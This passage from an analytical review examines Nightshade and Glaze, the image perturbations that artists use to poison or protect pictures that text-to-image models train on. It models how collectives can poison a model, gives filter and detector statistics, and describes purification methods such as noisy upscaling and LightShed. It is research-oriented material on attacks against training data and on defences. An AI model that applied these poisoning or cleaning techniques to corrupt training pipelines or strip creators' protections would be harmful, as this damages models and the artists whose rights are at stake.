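They do in a later version by Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. If every group's data carry the signal, and one ignores the terms for statistical error and the classifier's own flaws, a group is sure to win when

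own share + allies' share − rivals' share − clean share > 0

Suppose there are 80 clean car pictures alongside the 100 altered ones. If all the artists share the target "cow", the count is 100 − 80 = 20, so "cow" wins. If they split across 50 targets, each pair of artists has only two pictures for its target, which would lose a simple vote to the 80 for "car". The count for each pair is 2 − 98 − 80 = −176, which is too pessimistic because it treats the 98 rival pictures as if they all supported the same alternative. The 2026 paper also shows that members need not be a random sample of the population, although the guarantee weakens in proportion to how unusual their original data are.

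### Estimation and the choice of learning algorithm

A real group doesn't know how common its signal is or how strongly ordinary data oppose it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, let members pool their data to estimate these quantities before they act. The margin of error for *n* members is

*R* = √( ln(1/δ) / (2*n*) )

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At δ = 5%, 100 members can estimate a frequency to within about 12 percentage points, and 10,000 members to within 1.2. The absolute size of the group therefore matters as well as its share, so the same share may have more power on a larger platform.

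Nightshade's developers counted concepts in LAION and tested perturbations on public models. A single artist benefits from that research the first time she runs the program, without pooling her pictures with other artists'.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that the guaranteed success rate rises in steps, because each input that carries the signal has its own threshold at which the attack succeeds. If concepts behave the same way, artists could corrupt "griffin" long before they had any visible effect on "car".

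The trainer's choice of learning algorithm also matters, which is partly why α alone cannot predict what a crowd of artists will achieve. In *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work for assuming nearly optimal classifiers, and report that a group's effective size depends heavily on the algorithm. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Aspects of Machine Learning*, they also found that larger collectives are not always more successful against algorithms designed to treat groups of people fairly. Battiloro and colleagues cite work showing that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example, can also impede collectives.

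### Artists who target different concepts

An artist who alters images of cars and one who alters images of dragons mostly neither help nor hinder each other. Their signals don't overlap, so the penalties in the bounds disappear. This fits the Nightshade tests, in which the poisons for "dog" and "fantasy art" both worked in the same model. The separate attacks combine only when artists poison a great many concepts, which ruins the model in general.

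Poison for "dog" also affects "wolf", so attacks on these neighbouring concepts may interfere with each other if the program sends dogs toward cats and wolves toward chairs. The developers' main tests would not have revealed this because they used concepts with clearly distinct meanings.

A single attacker would concentrate on a few concepts, while independent artists spread their pictures over whatever they draw. An attacker with 1,000 shaded pictures could use 100 on each of ten concepts, about the number that worked in updates of finished models. Spread evenly over 200 concepts, the same pictures would provide only five each. The Nightshade paper suggests that owners coordinate on shared terms, and gives the hypothetical example of Disney agreeing with others on how to poison "Mermaid". The steps in the user guide don't include a way to see which concepts other users have chosen.

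### What weakens the alignment

Even if the program uses a fixed list of targets, artists' tags can make the results inconsistent. The guide recommends "girl" for a picture of a girl in a forest but "supergirl" for a picture of Supergirl. Two artists could reasonably tag the same painting differently and get different targets. A mistaken tag could also give a picture of a truck the target for cars. Artists are asked in the guide to include the tag in the caption, the alt text or the text near the picture, but not everyone will.

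Variation in captions alone seems to weaken the attack only slightly. In one test, the developers included captions about related concepts while keeping the target fixed. With 100 poisoned images, success on the original concept was 84%, compared with 85% for the standard method, while success on somewhat related concepts rose from 69% to 78%. Differences in how artists word their captions may therefore matter less than differences in the targets they choose.

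A low intensity setting makes a picture's push smaller but doesn't change its direction, so the picture doesn't work against those of other artists. If the effect were proportional to intensity, 100 pictures at half strength would have the same effect as 50 at full strength.

Glaze can change the direction in which Nightshade shifts a picture. According to the guide, the two programs "step on each other's toes a bit". If the artist runs Glaze second, as the university advises, it moves the picture's coordinates toward a style that varies from user to user, which may undo part of Nightshade's shift toward a common target. The guide gives no figure for the loss.

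Pictures treated only with Glaze add even less to an attack on a base model. The developers needed about 800 pictures to poison a concept with Glaze, compared with roughly 100 with Nightshade. Glazed pictures probably outnumber shaded ones, so counting all altered pictures would greatly overstate the amount of aligned poison.

### What artists decide and what the developers decide

A shared program also makes artists succeed or fail together. Suppose a perturbation has a 70% chance of working on a trainer's encoder. If 100 artists used unrelated programs, about 70 of their pictures would work, and rarely fewer than 60 or more than 80. If they all used the same program, in the extreme case either all 100 would work or none would. The average is 70 in both cases, but with a shared program the result is as unpredictable as a single attacker's.

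The table divides the features of the attack accordingly.

| Feature | Who determines it | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Which pictures to alter and where to post them | Each artist | A crowd |
| How much poison each concept gets | What artists happen to draw | A crowd |
| Intensity, tags and combinations of tools | Each artist, within the program's limits | A crowd |
| Method and choice of encoder | The developers | One attacker |
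| Direction of the push for each concept | The program, and the artist through her tag | One attacker, if users share targets |
| Response to new defences | The developers, for future pictures only | One slow attacker |

In the corruption model, the artists determine π, the probability that a given picture is altered, and the developers determine most of the corruption rule *K*. If users don't share targets, *K* becomes a mixture over many targets, but it still comes from the same program. A trainer can't predict which pictures the artists will alter, but can study the program's effects by downloading it and running it on as many clean pictures as needed.

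## Can trainers detect the altered pictures?

In laboratory tests, a detector trained on Nightshade's output recognised nearly all pictures altered by the program, while general-purpose filters missed more than half. When Nightshade's developers tested possible defences for their paper, they assumed that trainers would have access to the program, but none of the filters they tried was trained on its output.

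### Filters that look for anything unusual

The Nightshade paper tested defences on SDXL and on the small model trained from scratch, with 300 shaded pictures for each poisoned concept. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned pictures that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean pictures it flags, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

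| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | 47% | 10% | 73% | Under 5% |
| Poor caption match | 47% | 10% | 63% | Under 4% |
| Poor caption match, on pictures with false captions | 89% | 10% | 91% | – |
| Unusual gradient | Under 32% | 10% | – | – |

A pair's training loss is the model's error when it predicts the picture from the caption. Shaded pictures of dogs should have a high loss because their coordinates are close to a cat's. The developers calculated the loss with a clean model and flagged the pairs with the highest loss. But many ordinary web pictures also have a high loss, perhaps because the caption is a product number or the subject is very unusual. The developers add that unusual clean pictures help a model with rare cases, so throwing them out could make the model worse.

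The caption filter, which relies on an alignment model such as CLIP, works well against false captions but much less well against Nightshade. The developers think this is because an alignment model learns to match pictures with text and responds mostly to overall content, whereas a generator's encoder learns to rebuild pictures and responds more to fine detail, where the perturbation is.

Still, the filter flagged shaded pictures nearly five times as often as clean ones, so the perturbation does affect the alignment model somewhat. If a trainer sets the filter to discard the worst-matching tenth of clean pictures, it will also discard about half of the shaded ones. The developers also suggest that trainers could customise an alignment model to be sensitive to the same perturbations as the generator. Such a model might classify a shaded dog as a cat and detect a mismatch with the caption "dog".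 They left this for future work.

The gradient filter measures how each pair would change the model during training. The developers mixed 1% poison into a dataset and applied a standard outlier detector to these changes. The detector draws a boundary around the bulk of the data and flags whatever falls outside it, and it caught less than a third of the poison. A search for isolated outliers may miss Nightshade images because shaded pictures of one concept all change the model in similar ways, so they could form their own cluster.

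The developers also considered counting how often each concept appears, since 300 new pictures of dogs might noticeably raise the count for dogs. They drew two random samples of 500,000 image-text pairs from LAION, repeated this ten times, and found that over 19% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned pictures to the small model's training data changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the poisoned concepts. A test that flagged changes above 30% would therefore miss most poisoned concepts and flag many clean ones. Chance differences would be smaller in a collection of 600 million pictures, but news and fashion would still change what people post.

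These filters had little effect on attack success partly because the test used so many shaded pictures. A filter with 47% recall leaves 159 of 300, and 100 to 200 were enough in earlier tests. If the test had started with only 100, the same filter would have left 53, close to the 50 that gave a success rate of 70–80%. Filters would probably work better against an attack that used fewer of them.

A trainer could also combine the loss and caption filters. If their mistakes were independent, using both would catch 72% of the shaded pictures and discard 19% of the clean ones.

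### New captions for every picture

Trainers can instead discard all the original captions and have software write new ones. The developers tested this by training on captions written by BLIP, an early captioning model. Attack success fell by less than 6% in both models. BLIP still recognized the dog in a shaded picture of a dog, so its captions often named the poisoned concept or a related one. This kept the attack working, because the poison needs a caption that includes the word "dog".

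A more accurate captioning model doesn't solve this problem. A new caption would neutralize the poison only if the captioner made the same mistake as the generator's encoder and called the shaded dog a cat. The word "cat" would then be paired with cat-like coordinates, which is roughly what the model should learn. Comparing the old and new captions doesn't reveal that the picture was altered either, since both correctly mention a dog.

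The BLIP test shows that the poison can work even with captions that its makers did not choose. But BLIP's captions are short, and the test used 300 shaded pictures per concept, so it doesn't show how well fewer pictures would work with the long, detailed captions that trainers now generate.

### A detector trained on the tools' own output

Because the artists' tools are easy to obtain, *LightShed*'s developers could run them on clean pictures to produce altered examples and study the perturbations. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. This one learns to suppress the picture's content and reconstruct only the perturbation, whereas most autoencoders learn to rebuild the picture itself.

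For a clean picture, the reconstruction should be almost blank. For an altered one, it should contain a pattern. LightShed measures the difference with Shannon entropy, which describes how varied a set of values is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the reconstruction that has the value *i*. *H* is 0 if every value is the same, and about 0.08 if 1% of the values differ from the rest, all by the same amount. The default threshold is about 0.07, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, so a small trace is enough to flag a picture. LightShed can also subtract the reconstruction from the picture to remove the perturbation.

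In its developers' tests, LightShed flagged 99.98% of shaded pictures and no clean ones. The first figure is called "accuracy" in announcements by LightShed and the University of Cambridge, but it is the true-positive rate, so the detector missed about one shaded picture in 5,000. The developers also report that a single trained model can recognise pictures altered by different tools, including Glaze.

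That result concerns tools whose output was available for training, so it is weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on a tool it wasn't trained on. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* describes LightShed as also working on moderately processed pictures. Running the detector on shaded pictures downloaded from Instagram or ArtStation would be a simple way to measure how well it handles the changes websites make to uploads.

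### What else sets the detector off

An independent group at the University of California, Davis, tested LightShed on perturbations it had not been trained to find. The group published its analysis in December 2025 and a shorter version in 2026, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma). The researchers added six kinds of noise, three of them derived from the artists' tools, to the same clean picture. They applied each kind in six spatial patterns and at eight strengths, which gave 48 test pictures per kind.

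| Noise added to the picture | Average entropy of the reconstruction | Flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fine grain | 2.418 | 37 (77.1%) |
| Random, enlarged twice | 0.164 | 20 (41.7%) |
| Random, enlarged four times | 0.002 | 0 |
| From Glaze | 0.908 | 24 (50.0%) |
| From Nightshade | 1.271 | 45 (93.8%) |
| From Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 48 (100%) |

Many of the Glaze test pictures contained only a faint or patchy version of the tool's perturbation, so the 50% figure is not the detection rate for ordinary glazed pictures. Across all six kinds of noise, the detector flagged 31% of the pictures at the lowest strength and 72% at medium strength. The share fell to 67% at the two highest strengths, which the researchers attribute to heavy noise looking like artistic texture, but the drop amounts to two pictures out of 36. A picture altered at a low intensity setting may therefore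 be somewhat harder to detect, but it will also be a weaker poison.

LightShed may flag more clean pictures in practice than it did in testing. It flagged fine random noise, which has nothing to do with Nightshade, more often than noise from Glaze, so it might also flag a grainy photograph or a poor scan of a drawing. The 100% true-negative rate therefore depends on which clean pictures the developers tested, and a web collection contains many bad scans, old photographs and heavily compressed screenshots.

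The detector never flagged the coarsest noise. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* attributes this to such noise lying outside what LightShed learned. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tools don't produce fine random noise either, so the size of the grain seems to matter too.

In 2026, Martin and colleagues also tested LightShed on perturbations designed to be less regular, with finer noise in detailed areas, coarser noise in smooth ones, and random settings that changed from picture to picture. LightShed detected these more often than Glaze's noise but less often than Nightshade's. The researchers built the perturbations to test the detector rather than to protect art, so the result doesn't show that a tool could both evade detection and harm a model. They also didn't retrain the detector. If a new version of Nightshade used such perturbations, a trainer could download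 it and use it to retrain the detector.

### Why the perturbations are easy to learn

A detector like LightShed works only if the perturbations have something in common. To find out what they share, the Davis group took nine pictures in different styles and made four versions of each: clean, glazed, shaded, and shaded then glazed. They used the tools' default settings and passed all 36 pictures through LightShed.

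In the detector's feature space, the four versions of a picture stayed close together, but the shaded version was separate from the clean one, and the two glazed versions overlapped. The perturbations caused the strongest responses in the encoder's second and third layers, which lie between the layers that respond to simple edges and those that respond to larger structures. So the tools barely change a picture's overall content as LightShed encodes it, but they change its finer features in a consistent way. This fits the BLIP result, since a captioning model can still identify what an altered picture shows.

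The group then used the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into waves of different widths and directions. Broad shading appears as low frequencies and fine detail as high ones, and strong edges in a few directions produce a star-shaped pattern. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade followed the star already present in the clean picture, whereas random noise would add energy in all directions. These regular changes are easier for an autoencoder to learn and reconstruct.

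Parts of this analysis are weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. In one test, the maps for a drawing of a cube show both tools reducing the lowest frequencies, while a summary graph for the same drawing shows an increase. Another test blacks out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measures how far the result differs from the altered picture. The group found that its maps follow the objects and lighting in the picture, and concluded that the perturbations do too. But when the perturbation is faint, the difference mostly depends on how bright the blacked-out patch was, so any faint perturbation, even random noise, would give a similar map.

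The detection results are better evidence that the perturbations have a common structure, and the way the tools work gives a reason to expect one. Only some small pixel changes move an encoder's coordinates far, and which ones do depends on the picture and the encoder. Every user runs the same program to find these changes, so its results probably share features that a random pattern would not have. If so, the developers could not make the perturbations completely irregular without weakening the poison.

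### Why using both tools makes detection easier

The University of Chicago recommends applying Nightshade before Glaze. In tests on composite pictures using this order, reconstructions from the combined noise had almost twice the entropy of those from Nightshade's noise alone, and the detector flagged all 48 pictures. Glaze adds its own perturbation on top of Nightshade's, so the total change is larger. The Fourier maps also showed that the combination added energy over a wider range of frequencies than either tool did alone.

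The combination of Glaze and Nightshade was clearly easier to detect than Glaze alone, which the detector flagged in only half of the pictures. The difference from Nightshade alone was three pictures out of 48, which could be chance. Nightshade's noise was already so easy to detect that adding Glaze could not raise the detection rate much. Being easy to detect helps an artist who wants trainers to discard her pictures, but if she hopes to poison a model, it is a drawback of protecting her style at the same time.

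### Searching for one picture in 10,000

A filter's precision depends heavily on how common altered pictures are. The precisions in the Nightshade paper imply that altered pictures made up about 37% of the test data for the loss filter and 27% for the caption filter. The share is probably far smaller in a large web collection, which would make the same filters less precise.

Suppose that one picture in 10,000 is altered. A million pictures would then include 100 altered ones. A filter with 47% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would catch 47 of them and also flag 99,990 clean pictures, or about 2,100 clean pictures for each altered one it caught. The general formula, where *r* is the share of pictures that are altered, is

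clean pictures flagged per altered picture caught = false-positive rate × (1 − *r*) / (recall × *r*)

The same filter is much more useful for a concept whose pictures come mostly from artists. If half of a trainer's griffin pictures are altered, the filter flags only about one clean picture for every five altered ones it catches. A trainer could therefore make better use of a mediocre filter by applying it only to concepts that seem at risk.

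LightShed's 100% true-negative rate comes from a finite test, so it can't prove that the detector never flags a clean picture. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of clean pictures, the chance that it flags none of *n* clean test pictures is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest false-positive rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, about 3/*n*. The table applies this limit to a collection of 5 billion pictures, of which 500,000 are altered.

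| Clean test pictures, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Clean pictures flagged in the collection, at most | Clean pictures flagged per altered picture, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 million | 30 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 3.75 million | 7.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 150,000 | 0.3 |

If LightShed's 99.98% figure comes from a simple count with at least one miss, the developers must have tested about 4,000 shaded pictures or more, because a single miss in a smaller set would have given a lower percentage. If they also tested 4,000 clean pictures, the second row applies, and most of the pictures the detector flags in a large collection could still be clean. The detector would have to classify roughly 30,000 clean pictures without a mistake to guarantee that at least about half of the flagged pictures are altered.

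These limits all assume the test pictures resemble the collection. Running the detector on a few million pictures from LAION, which predates the artists' tools, would give a far better estimate than the published test.

How much false positives matter depends on the trainer's goal. Counting altered pictures, or proving that a particular picture has been through Nightshade, requires a very low false-positive rate, but a trainer who only wants clean data can tolerate more. Losing 0.075% of a collection is trivial, and even losing 10% may be acceptable to trainers who already discard most of what they collect, as the makers of LAION-Aesthetic did. The greater risk is that the false positives are concentrated in one kind of picture. If the detector flags grain or heavy brushwork as a perturbation, the trainer could lose a large share of its clean paintings even though the overall loss is small.

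### Do trainers use such detectors?

No trainer appears to have said publicly that it screens its data for shaded or glazed pictures. LightShed's code is available only on request and only for research, so a company can't simply download it. But the method and the tools that alter the pictures are public, and a company with experience in training image models could build its own version.

The computing time needed to run a detector would probably not deter a large trainer. If one graphics processor can check 100 pictures a second, five billion pictures would take nearly 14,000 processor-hours, about 9% of the 150,000 hours that the Nightshade paper gives for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. Someone would also have to update the detector as the tools change. A company that believes only one picture in 10,000 is altered may decide that a detector isn't worth the trouble, while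 one that trains mainly on art sites has more reason to use it.

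## Can trainers clean the altered pictures and use them anyway?

Independent researchers have repeatedly cleaned pictures altered with Glaze or Mist well enough to copy an artist's style from them. There is much less evidence on Nightshade. LightShed's developers report that they can remove its perturbation, but it seems no one has published a test that trains a base model on the cleaned pictures to see whether the poison is gone. Trainers can also discard a suspect picture, so cleaning makes sense only if the picture is hard to replace and takes little effort to clean.

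### Subtracting the perturbation or redrawing the picture

An altered picture is the original *x* plus a perturbation δ. One way to clean it is to estimate δ and subtract the estimate. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* gives LightShed's version of this as

cleaned picture = (*x* + δ) − δ̂

where δ̂ is the perturbation that LightShed's autoencoder reconstructs. The cleaned picture differs from the original by δ − δ̂, so a perfect estimate would restore every pixel. An imperfect one leaves some of the perturbation behind, and may take away some of the picture's own texture too. The cleaner has to learn what the perturbation looks like from examples, which anyone who can run the artists' tool can produce. The developers of *GLEAN* also trained their remover on a tool's output, in their case that of Glaze 2.1.

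The other way is to have a general image model redraw the picture. The trainer adds random noise, which hides faint patterns, and a model trained on ordinary pictures then fills in likely detail. This works without any examples from the artists' tool. However, stronger noise destroys more of the original along with the perturbation, and the detail the model fills in may differ from what was lost.

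IMPRESS, a purifier from 2023, also needs no examples. When a generator's encoder compresses a clean picture and its decoder rebuilds it, the picture looks much the same. A glazed picture changes more, because its compressed form describes a different style from the one a person sees. IMPRESS searches for a picture that looks like the glazed one but changes little when compressed and rebuilt.

### Human ratings of cleaned pictures

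When Shan and colleagues introduced Glaze, they tested whether a copyist could defeat it by adding noise to the pictures or compressing them. They then tried to restore the lost quality with a denoiser or an upscaler, a model that adds detail to a small or blurry picture. They also tried a training method meant to resist perturbations. Glaze remained effective in these tests, as artists still judged the copies to be poor.

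Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, reached the opposite conclusion with nearly the same methods. They noticed that the upscaler magnified the marks left by compression, but that its makers had trained it on pictures with added noise. So instead of compressing the picture, they added noise to it and then ran the upscaler, a method they call "noisy upscaling".

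They tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, all at their strongest settings, but not Nightshade. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they altered 18 pictures, cleaned them and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the result. Each fine-tuned model then made pictures for ten prompts. Five people compared each picture with one from a model fine-tuned on the artist's unaltered work, and chose which was better in quality and which was closer to the artist's style.

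People would prefer the copy made from cleaned pictures half the time if cleaning removed the protection completely, and almost never if the protection still worked perfectly. The table averages the published results for quality and style.

| Treatment before fine-tuning | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Random noise only | 32.5% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
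| Improved version of IMPRESS | 31.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| DiffPure (noise, then redrawing) | 34.8% | 36.6% | 28.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 40.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Best of the four, chosen for each prompt | 53.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Noisy upscaling did best of the single methods but fell just short of 50%. By this measure, it closed more than 80% of the gap between altered and unaltered pictures for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and about 60% for Glaze. Hönig and colleagues' claim that copies from cleaned pictures were on average indistinguishable from ordinary ones depends on the last row. There, raters chose the best of four attempts and compared it with a single attempt from unaltered work. A real copyist can also make four attempts, but because the unaltered work got only one, a score above 50% doesn't mean that cleaned pictures are better training material than originals.

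Glaze was already weak before any cleaning. The original Glaze tests imply a figure of at most 10% in the first row, but Hönig and colleagues got 26.5%. They attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which they took from a public library and did not adapt to defeat Glaze.

The results also varied widely between artists. After noisy upscaling, raters preferred the copy of one contemporary artist's glazed work 12% of the time for quality and 30% for style. For another, the figures were 54% and 58%. Hönig and colleagues found that cleaning worked worst for artists whose work the model copied badly even from unaltered pictures. An artist can't check in advance whether she is one of them.

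The raters were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to help expose weaknesses in the tools. An illustrator might notice faults the raters missed, but Hönig and colleagues reply that the raters resemble the customers an artist could lose.

### The Glaze team's reply

*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), by the Glaze team, had already rejected IMPRESS. According to Hönig and colleagues, it mainly objected that the IMPRESS study relied on automatic scores and that the method did poorly on contemporary artists, whose work was not already in the model. Noisy upscaling has neither problem. In human ratings, it scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

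The University of Chicago group took the new attack more seriously. It thanked the researchers for disclosing the attack before publication and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. The group compared noisy upscaling to firing a shotgun at a picture and having a model paint over the holes. The model also paints over the artist's pixels, so removing more of the Glaze removes more of the style. The group found this damage worst on faces, textured art and high-contrast work, and conceded that flat, smooth styles were more vulnerable to the attack.

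Hönig and colleagues reported that noisy upscaling also defeated Glaze 2.0, but they tested that version on one artist, who draws in a cartoon style, and did not collect new human ratings. The Glaze team says cartoons are an easy case for the attack. The test shows that 2.0 failed for that kind of art, but not whether it would fail for heavily textured painting.

The team responded with Glaze 2.1, which it described as a short-term change to the algorithm. The evidence that it works consists of sample pictures: detailed photographs, highly textured art, and art with smooth gradients or flat colours. The team first tested 2.1 against its own version of noisy upscaling, and later added results with the attackers' code, which it acknowledged gave better-looking pictures. Nobody seems to have repeated the human ratings for 2.1. *GLEAN* trained its removal method on 2.1 and describes the results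 as promising. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* presents the current version, 2.2, as an update for newer graphics cards and mentions no further defence.

The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect tools do harm. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a broken tool will post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team compares its program to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and believes most artists understand this. Who is right depends on what artists would do without the tool. A partial defence is better than none for an illustrator who has to post samples to find customers, but an artist who would have kept her work offline may be worse off.

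### LightShed's removal of Nightshade

*LightShed* is the main published attempt to remove Nightshade's perturbation, and the clearest evidence that the perturbation can be subtracted. Its developers trained it on pictures altered by Nightshade, and it detected nearly every shaded picture. They report "effectively depoisoning" these pictures, and conclude on the project page that Nightshade and Glaze cannot reliably prevent models from training on protected work.

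The abstract and the project page give exact rates for detection but none for removal, which is harder. A detector only has to find some trace of the perturbation, but a cleaner has to remove enough of it to move the picture's coordinates back to the right region. If a shaded picture of a dog has coordinates close to a cat's, subtracting a rough estimate of the perturbation might leave them halfway between dog and cat, and a generator trained on the picture would still learn something wrong about dogs.

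A remover can be trained on plenty of a tool's output and still clean it badly. In the February 2026 study described below, which used the version of LightShed that its developers had trained for Mist, raters judged the results clearly worse than pictures from a model trained on unaltered photographs. This doesn't prove that LightShed fails on Nightshade, whose perturbation it detects very easily.

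### Cleaning with ordinary image editors

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, asked whether a copyist still needs a tool built to remove the alterations. They gave general image editors altered pictures and a short written instruction to remove noise. The editors included FLUX, three versions of Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's GPT-4o image model.

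The study covers eight cases and six protection schemes, but Mist is the only artists' tool among them. The others are a defence against deepfakes, three kinds of watermark, and SIREN, which is the closest of the five to the artists' case. SIREN adds a faint mark to an artist's pictures that carries over to anything produced by a model fine-tuned on them. When a model was fine-tuned on 819 marked pictures of Pokémon, every picture it generated carried the mark. When FLUX cleaned the pictures before fine-tuning, only 1.6% of the generated pictures did.

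Pleimling and colleagues tested two uses of pictures altered with Mist. In one, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on 19 of Van Gogh's paintings and used CLIP to identify the style of the images the model produced.

| Paintings used for fine-tuning | Van Gogh was CLIP's first guess | Van Gogh was among its first three |
|---|---|---|
| Altered with Mist | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Cleaned with INSIGHT, a specialised remover | 0.7% | 48.2% |
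| Cleaned with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% |

FLUX did better than the specialised method, which also requires a photograph of each altered picture. But CLIP rarely ranked Van Gogh first in any row, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on unaltered paintings, so it is unclear how much of the style FLUX recovered. Van Gogh is also an unusual choice, because his work is already well represented in the base model.

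The other use was Textual Inversion on groups of five cat photographs. Fifteen people judged the pictures generated from photographs cleaned with GPT-4o to be better depictions of cats than those generated from unaltered photographs in more than 80% of pairs. In a second test, six people preferred GPT-4o's results to those of LightShed and noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the question.

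The conclusion about Mist is uncertain because raters showed no statistically significant preference between pictures from unaltered photographs and pictures from photographs altered with Mist and not cleaned. The first test had only 100 pairs for five treatments, or roughly 20 each, which may have been too few to detect a moderate effect. But if Mist did not clearly harm the pictures, the test can't show that an editor removed the protection, and GPT-4o may have won mainly because it makes pictures look better. Raters still preferred pictures from unaltered photographs to LightShed's in over 85% of pairs, so LightShed's subtraction may have left the pictures in a worse state than Mist had.

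### Cleaning with a model the tool wasn't built for

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why general editors remove perturbations they were never designed to remove. A program such as Mist computes its perturbation against one particular model, and the perturbation may not fool others. An image classifier that isn't fooled labels the picture correctly but leaves the perturbation in it. A generator produces a new picture, so if it isn't fooled, it redraws what the original shows without the perturbation. Anyone can then use the copy with any model, including the one the perturbation was meant to fool.

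Researchers built two cleaners to test this and trained both on unaltered public pictures. VAE-Trans keeps a generator's decoder but retrains its encoder to give altered pictures more accurate coordinates. EditorClean adds a little noise to the picture, then rebuilds it with a transformer-based editor whose design is very different from that of the model the protections target.

The tests covered 2,100 editing tasks and six protections, including Mist and PhotoGuard but neither Glaze nor Nightshade. The researchers edited each cleaned picture and compared the result with the same edit of the original, using PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio):

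PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( (largest possible pixel value)² / average squared difference )

EditorClean gained between 3 and 6 decibels over uncleaned altered pictures and lowered FID by 50–70%. A gain of 3 decibels means that the squared difference has halved, and 6 decibels that it has fallen to a quarter. EditorClean typically scored about 2 decibels higher than earlier cleaners and lowered FID by a further 30%. The study used pictures of celebrities, objects and animals, so it doesn't show how well EditorClean preserves a painter's brushwork.

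Some protections may fail against editing even if nobody cleans the picture. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested several on photographs and artworks and found that most edits still followed the written instruction. Sometimes the perturbation made the edit fit the instruction better. The editing model replaces the perturbation as it would noise, which gives it more freedom to follow the instruction. But the model was frozen, meaning it did not learn from the pictures, and a perturbation that helps with editing could still mislead a model trained on them.

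Nightshade may be less effective against newer models, because its developers computed its perturbations against generators from 2022 and 2023. The poison carried over between the four models they tested, but Zhao and colleagues found that other perturbations transferred poorly between designs. If Nightshade's also transfer poorly to the new encoders in recent generators, a trainer who uses one of those encoders would have little to clean. Zhao and colleagues add that ordinary software can also weaken the protection by accident when it reprocesses pictures.

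A trainer can also leave the picture as it is and change the training. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion* (Styborski, 2025) reports that a modified training procedure called SZT made Textual Inversion much more robust to every poison tested and gave better pictures than earlier defences. Textual Inversion leaves the model frozen, so a procedure designed for it might not suit base training.

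### Perturbations built to survive cleaning

The developers of a protection can run a known cleaner while they compute the perturbation and keep only changes that survive it. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with the deepfake defence, using SDXL as the cleaner. They recomputed the perturbation for 17 pictures that SDXL had already cleaned successfully, and the new perturbation survived cleaning in about three of them. When they tried it with SIREN, the new marks were as easy to remove as the old ones. In both cases the optimisation stopped making progress after a few steps.

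These attempts don't rule out a better design, because attackers carried them out on a small scale and neither scheme was built for artists. *AntiPure* (2025), by contrast, describes a perturbation designed from the start to mislead the purifying model, making it misjudge fine detail and how much noise it still has to remove. In the developers' tests, enough of the perturbation survived common purifiers to distort the output of a model fine-tuned on the cleaned pictures. But the tests covered only purification by diffusion models, and only fine-tuning. A cleaner trained on AntiPure's own output, as LightShed is on Nightshade's, is a different threat.

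Toolmakers could also put the perturbation in broad, smooth variations (the low frequencies), since redrawing mostly replaces fine detail. Pleimling and colleagues tested a watermark that does this, VINE, and software still recognised it in 87.8% of pictures after FLUX had redrawn them. But the pattern was concentrated at the edges, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture reduced the figure to 6.6%. A poison might also be harder to hide this way, because Nightshade has to shift a generator's coordinates a long way, while a watermark only has to be recognisable to its owner's software. Broad changes in tone strong enough to shift them that far might be easy to see on flat colours.

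### Why results on fine-tuning may not carry over

The human ratings for Glaze cover fine-tuning, those for Mist cover fine-tuning and Textual Inversion, and Zhao and colleagues mostly tested editing. None of these studies tested Nightshade. *LightShed* did, but its abstract and project page describe removing the perturbation and don't mention training a base model afterwards. The nearest evidence from outside the artists' tools is a brief result by Zhao and colleagues, who report that their cleaners also restored the usefulness of "unlearnable examples", pictures perturbed so that a model trained on them learns little.

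The Glaze team's point about lost detail should matter less for someone training a base model than for someone copying an artist's style. A copyist wants the artist's brushwork and palette, which redrawing damages. A base-model trainer mainly wants pictures captioned "car" to look like cars, and a slightly smoothed painting of a car still does.

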